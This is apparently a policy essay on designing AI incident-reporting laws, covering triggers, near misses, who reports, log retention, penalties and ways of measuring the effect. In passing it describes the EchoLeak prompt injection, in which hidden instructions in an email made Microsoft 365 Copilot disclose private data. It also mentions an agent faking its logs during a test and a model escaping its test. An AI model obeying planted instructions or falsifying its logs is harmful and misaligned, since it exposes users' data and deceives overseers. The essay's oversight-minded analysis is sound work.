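In other fields, organisations have found it easiest to avoid reporting when the law lets them judge whether an event counts. Wei and Heim give an example from the car industry, where federal rules were vague about which documents on safety defects manufacturers had to hand over. During investigations, manufacturers denied that there were defects or that the problems affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problem investigators had raised.

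California's deception trigger leaves the developer to decide whether an episode "materially increased catastrophic risk". A trigger would work better if it described something an outsider could check, such as an agent gaining access to a computer that nobody had authorised it to use. NHTSA's crash order does this by basing the duty to report on whether the software was running, and a similar rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without any argument about the odds of catastrophe. Such a rule may also be easier to defend in American courts. Bommasani and colleagues say judges are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than one that calls for subjective opinions.

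Reporting rules built around clear-cut events are a poor fit for harm that is spread thinly over many users. Suppose people ask a chatbot 10 million health questions a month and it gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000. That makes 100 dangerous answers a month, but each affected user sees only one and may not know it was wrong. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. A workable answer would be one report for each flaw, with a regularly updated estimate of how often it has occurred. The regulator could then see whether the flaw was becoming more common without reading 100 nearly identical reports.

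Proposals for AI schemes generally combine compulsory and voluntary reports, but differ on how much should be compulsory. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues surveyed research on American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security. They recommend starting with a few severe kinds of event and widening the list later, because broad rules at the outset overwhelm an agency with reports it can't use. They would also let the agency update the definitions without waiting for a new law.

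CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a more ambitious national framework, with compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and a separate channel for the public. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a later CSET paper argued that companies should have to report all incidents and near misses, however minor. Supporters of a broad reporting duty argue that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total.

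That argument is stronger for AI than for workplaces, because the same flaw in an AI system affects many people. But the FDA was slow to act on surgical staplers despite having many reports, which counts against sending everything to the regulator. Requiring companies to record a wide range of incidents but report only a narrower set, as Britain does with injuries, would largely address both concerns, provided that the regulator regularly inspects a sample of the unreported records.

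### Near misses and events during testing

Near misses are the most plentiful source of lessons in other fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in health care may be up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. They are even more useful in AI, because a near miss at one customer is a warning to everyone who uses the same model. Yet Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for tracking them.

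If a regulator expected 20 harmful events a year and 300 near misses for each one, there would be 6,000 near misses. Developers could record them all in a standard form and send the regulator totals by type. The regulator could then request 200 of these records at random to check that developers were classifying near misses honestly.

Tests need a different rule because developers provoke bad behaviour in them on purpose. When a model lies in a test of whether it will lie, that is no more an incident than a car hitting a wall in a crash test. The law could require an immediate report whenever a model under test affects a person or computer outside the test. Developers could record unexpected behaviour that stays within the test, such as an agent faking its logs during a hacking exercise, as a near miss. California could adopt this rule by changing its definition of an incident. The EU would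 first have to settle whether the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing covers a model that escapes its test.

### Who should report?

Researchers compared two sources of data on injuries in Michigan and two on accidents at sea, and found that each source had missed many events. Even for collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which are well reported, the American database depends on several sources. Wei and Heim report that air traffic staff filed 7% of its reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already filed.

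This lesson carries over to AI, since developers have the logs but users often see the harm. Few users would contact a regulator, though. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. For AI, the service provider may be a small company that built its product on another company's model. If only the model's developer has a duty to report, many complaints will never reach anyone required to act on them.

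One remedy is to make businesses that sell AI products pass serious complaints on to the developer, as American hospitals must do with device injuries. This would be a small burden on them, and the developer could look up the conversation in its logs. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's users can already include a conversation's identifier when they report a problem. China has gone part of the way by requiring AI services to give users a channel for complaints. Gailmard and colleagues would keep reports from such businesses voluntary, which is easier on small firms but risks the low reporting rates that voluntary schemes have had in hospitals.

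### Who should receive the reports?

Of the provisions in American breach laws, notice to a regulator has the most consistent evidence behind it. Aviation and rail schemes, however, send confidential reports to NASA because it can't punish anyone. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to collect reports that make its own work look bad, which is another reason to use a separate body.

AI incident reporting probably needs both kinds of recipient, but the proposals differ on which agencies they should be. Gailmard and colleagues would extend existing schemes, so that faults in AI medical devices were reported to the FDA and AI faults in cars to NHTSA. Both agencies have expert staff and can order recalls. CSET warns that separate rules for each state or industry will produce records that nobody can combine.

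General-purpose models make CSET's objection serious. If the same model gives a hospital a wrong dose and a bank a wrong credit decision, two agencies might each see one odd mistake and not suspect the model. A single entry point for reports could solve this. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes reports of spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. An AI equivalent could record the exact model and version in every report, keep a copy, and forward the case to the FDA or NHTSA. Its staff could then see that both mistakes came from the same model.

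### What an investigator needs

Incident reports in other fields have often brought no improvement because nobody checked that the fix was made. For instance, OSHA's auditors found no evidence that the problem had been fixed in most of the employer inquiries they sampled. The same could easily happen with AI, because an inspector can't tell by looking whether a problem remains.

Ezell and colleagues propose a method for finding out why an AI agent caused harm. It divides the possible causes into three groups: how the developer built the system, the circumstances the agent was working in, and the agent's own errors, such as overlooking information or misunderstanding an instruction. They apply it to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose private data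 without the user doing anything.

Public information shows part of the cause, which is that Copilot read emails from strangers and its software did not filter out the hidden instructions. It is unclear whether the model failed to distinguish these instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and followed them anyway. This matters because marking more clearly who wrote each piece of text might fix only the first problem. Ezell and colleagues say that to find out, investigators would need Copilot's activity logs, any written reasoning the model produced, and a record of the changes Microsoft made before and after the patch. Written reasoning is useful but not conclusive, since it doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

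Developers may delete this evidence before anyone asks for it. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. If a company with a 30-day limit discovers an incident three weeks after it happened and takes the full 15 days that California allows to report it, the company will have deleted the log six days before the report arrives, unless it chose to save it.

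A law could require developers to preserve the relevant logs as soon as they suspect an incident. Ezell and colleagues also propose that developers keep logs for longer where agents do riskier work, such as making purchases from users' accounts, and give investigators secure access to the version of the model involved. Reports could stay short, with redacted logs and details of the tools the agent used.

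Investigators should also follow up on the permanent repair as well as the emergency fix. Chen and colleagues found that faulty code caused 21.5% of the severe incidents they examined, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Engineers under pressure often returned to an earlier version instead. That restores the service, but the fault may come back with the next update.

This takes expertise that governments may lack. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. They suggest partnerships with universities, citing a project in which academics identified harmful drug reactions sooner than the FDA did alone. CSET wants a permanent, independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, as the NTSB does for transport accidents. The NTSB has no power to regulate, which Wei and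 Heim think makes companies more willing to cooperate. A permanent agency would cost more but could retain expertise between incidents.

### Protecting people who report

Most AI proposals cite aviation's confidential scheme as their model, but Wei and Heim doubt it will transfer. Few American railways joined their version. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. The American aviation regulator's close relationship with its industry could turn into undue influence if an AI regulator copied it.

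These doubts concern companies more than individuals. An engineer who sees a dangerous test result has the same reasons to stay silent as a train driver who damages a switch, so protecting employees should work well in AI too. But the protection has to cover more than reports of lawbreaking. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower laws cover only such reports, while a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not break any law. They also describe how some companies threaten, in their terms of service, to ban outside researchers who test for safety flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work.

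Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbour for companies, under which a developer that reports promptly and openly would escape punishment unless it had been wilfully negligent. The EPA's experience suggests that developers would report under this rule only if they expected the regulator to find out anyway. The safe harbour should also exclude repeated violations, as the EPA's policy does.

### Penalties for silence

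Employers in other fields had little to lose by not reporting, because fines were small and inspectors rarely came. AI developers face the same calculation with larger sums. Suppose an honest report would delay a product and cost a developer $20 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the developer would save money by not reporting even if the state was certain to find out. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. At that level, reporting would save the company money if the chance of discovery was above 6.7%.

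Companies that fail to report incidents can face penalties other than fines, as when Cruise lost its licence, and even a large fine deters nobody if regulators never impose it. But California's fine is low enough that the duty to report relies mainly on developers' goodwill and fear of bad publicity. Because there are few AI developers, a regulator can raise the chance of discovering unreported incidents much more cheaply than OSHA can.

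### What to publish

In other industries, publicizing violations found by inspectors made employers and mine owners behave better. There is no equally good evidence for publishing what firms report about themselves, and doing so gives them a reason to report less. An AI regulator should therefore publish its own findings about what went wrong and how the developer responded, but be more cautious about publishing developers' first reports.

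Gailmard and colleagues found that all eleven reporting systems they examined gave the public some access to data. Outside researchers have used the FDA's database of drug reactions to look for dangerous combinations of medicines. But Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that AI incident reports, like reports on devices and crashes, would mean little without usage figures. Bommasani and colleagues propose that companies that distribute models publish figures on downloads, queries or users, which would also cover models whose developers can't see who is running them.

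### Four objections

A notification scheme could bring in more reports than regulators can handle. Chen and colleagues' search found hundreds of thousands of AI-related incidents at Microsoft over 45 months, and even 200,000 would be about 4,400 a month from one company. But 85.5% of the severe incidents they examined were slow or failing services rather than bad output, and a safety law need not cover service problems. Software can also do much of the sorting. Abraham and colleagues, for example, used a language model to classify 1,200 incidents from a public database. People still have to do the investigating, so the regulator must decide which reports to pursue. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, Singer and colleagues count this among the early choices that will affect how the state manages AI risks for years.

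Companies also reasonably fear that a report will be used against them in court, and this fear can distort their records as well as their reports. One solution is to bar lawyers from using the report itself but leave the underlying logs and facts open to the courts. Victims would lose little if developers had to preserve those logs, and companies could not hide an incident merely by reporting it. Total secrecy would be a mistake, because manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep the public from learning about product defects, as Wei and Heim note.

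Bommasani and colleagues respond to the trade-secrets objection by arguing that developers lose almost nothing by publishing what their competitors already know, and can give the rest to the government in confidence, provided that it protects the information properly. This answers most of the objection, but the regulator should decide what counts as secret, because a company that decides for itself can withhold the account of its own mistake.

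The hardest objection is that attackers will learn from the reports. Cybersecurity deals with this by first telling the people who can repair a flaw, then publishing it later. The delay is harder to set for AI, because developers can't always remove a weakness from a model as they would patch a program. A trick that defeats one company's model often works on others too, so the regulator would have to alert several developers before it told the public. The regulator's files would also attract thieves. It could reduce that risk by leaving full logs with the developer until an investigator needs them, which would also protect the private conversations in the logs. Removing names isn't enough to protect privacy, since researchers have shown they can often identify people in data without names.

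### Measuring the effect from the first year

Most of the schemes researchers have studied began without any plan to measure their effects. An AI regulator could start by ordering developers to keep their internal incident records for the year before the duty to report takes effect. Without those records, it would have nothing to compare the first year of reporting with.

To estimate how many reports are missing, the regulator could audit the incidents that developers decided not to report. Sampling random conversations would not work because reportable events are so rare. Suppose a developer's monitors and staff flag 10,000 episodes in a year as possibly serious, and the developer concludes that it doesn't have to report them. The regulator reads 300 at random. If 6 of these (2%) meet the legal definition, the developer probably failed to report about 200. If none does, the true share is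 very likely below 1%, but there could still be up to 100 missing reports. The audit would also miss anything that nobody flagged, which Microsoft's figures suggest could be a lot.

Reports from outsiders can help a regulator estimate how many incidents developers fail to report. Suppose victims, users and journalists tell the regulator about 40 incidents that meet the definition, and developers had reported 24 of them. Developers then seem to be reporting about 60%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 45% to 75%. If they filed 60 reports in all, the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 60 × 40 ÷ 24, or 100 incidents. The real total is probably higher, because developers are more likely to report an incident that outsiders already know about.

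News coverage alone is not enough to track AI incidents. It can reveal a particular incident missing from official records, but it is a poor guide to whether incidents are becoming more common. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving incidents in a public database built from media reports with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving together perfectly. Some of the mismatch arose because the database also included crashes outside California and Teslas with a human driver.

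Whether developers are behaving more safely is a separate question, and no single figure can answer it. The regulator could follow several from the start:

| Measure | Sign of improvement | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days between an incident and its discovery | Falls | A developer may claim that it discovered the incident later than it did |
| Share of incidents that the developer found before outsiders did | Rises | It also rises if outsiders stop complaining |
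| Share of repairs that pass a repeat of the original failure | Rises | The developer may train the model on that one test |
| Occurrences of a repaired flaw per million uses | Falls, and stays low in later versions | It depends on honest usage figures |

These figures would show change but not its cause. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover largely the same companies, so there is no comparison group of similar developers without a reporting duty. The regulator could create a comparison. If it learned of 60 minor flaws in a year that might affect several companies' models, it could alert all the other developers to 30 of them, chosen at random, and delay the alerts on the remaining 30 for three months.

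The regulator could then test every major model for all 60 flaws in an afternoon, without relying on anyone's reports. If the flaws it had announced became rarer than the ones it had held back, the alerts had made other companies' models safer. OSHA could never do this with food slicers, because it would have to visit thousands of kitchens.
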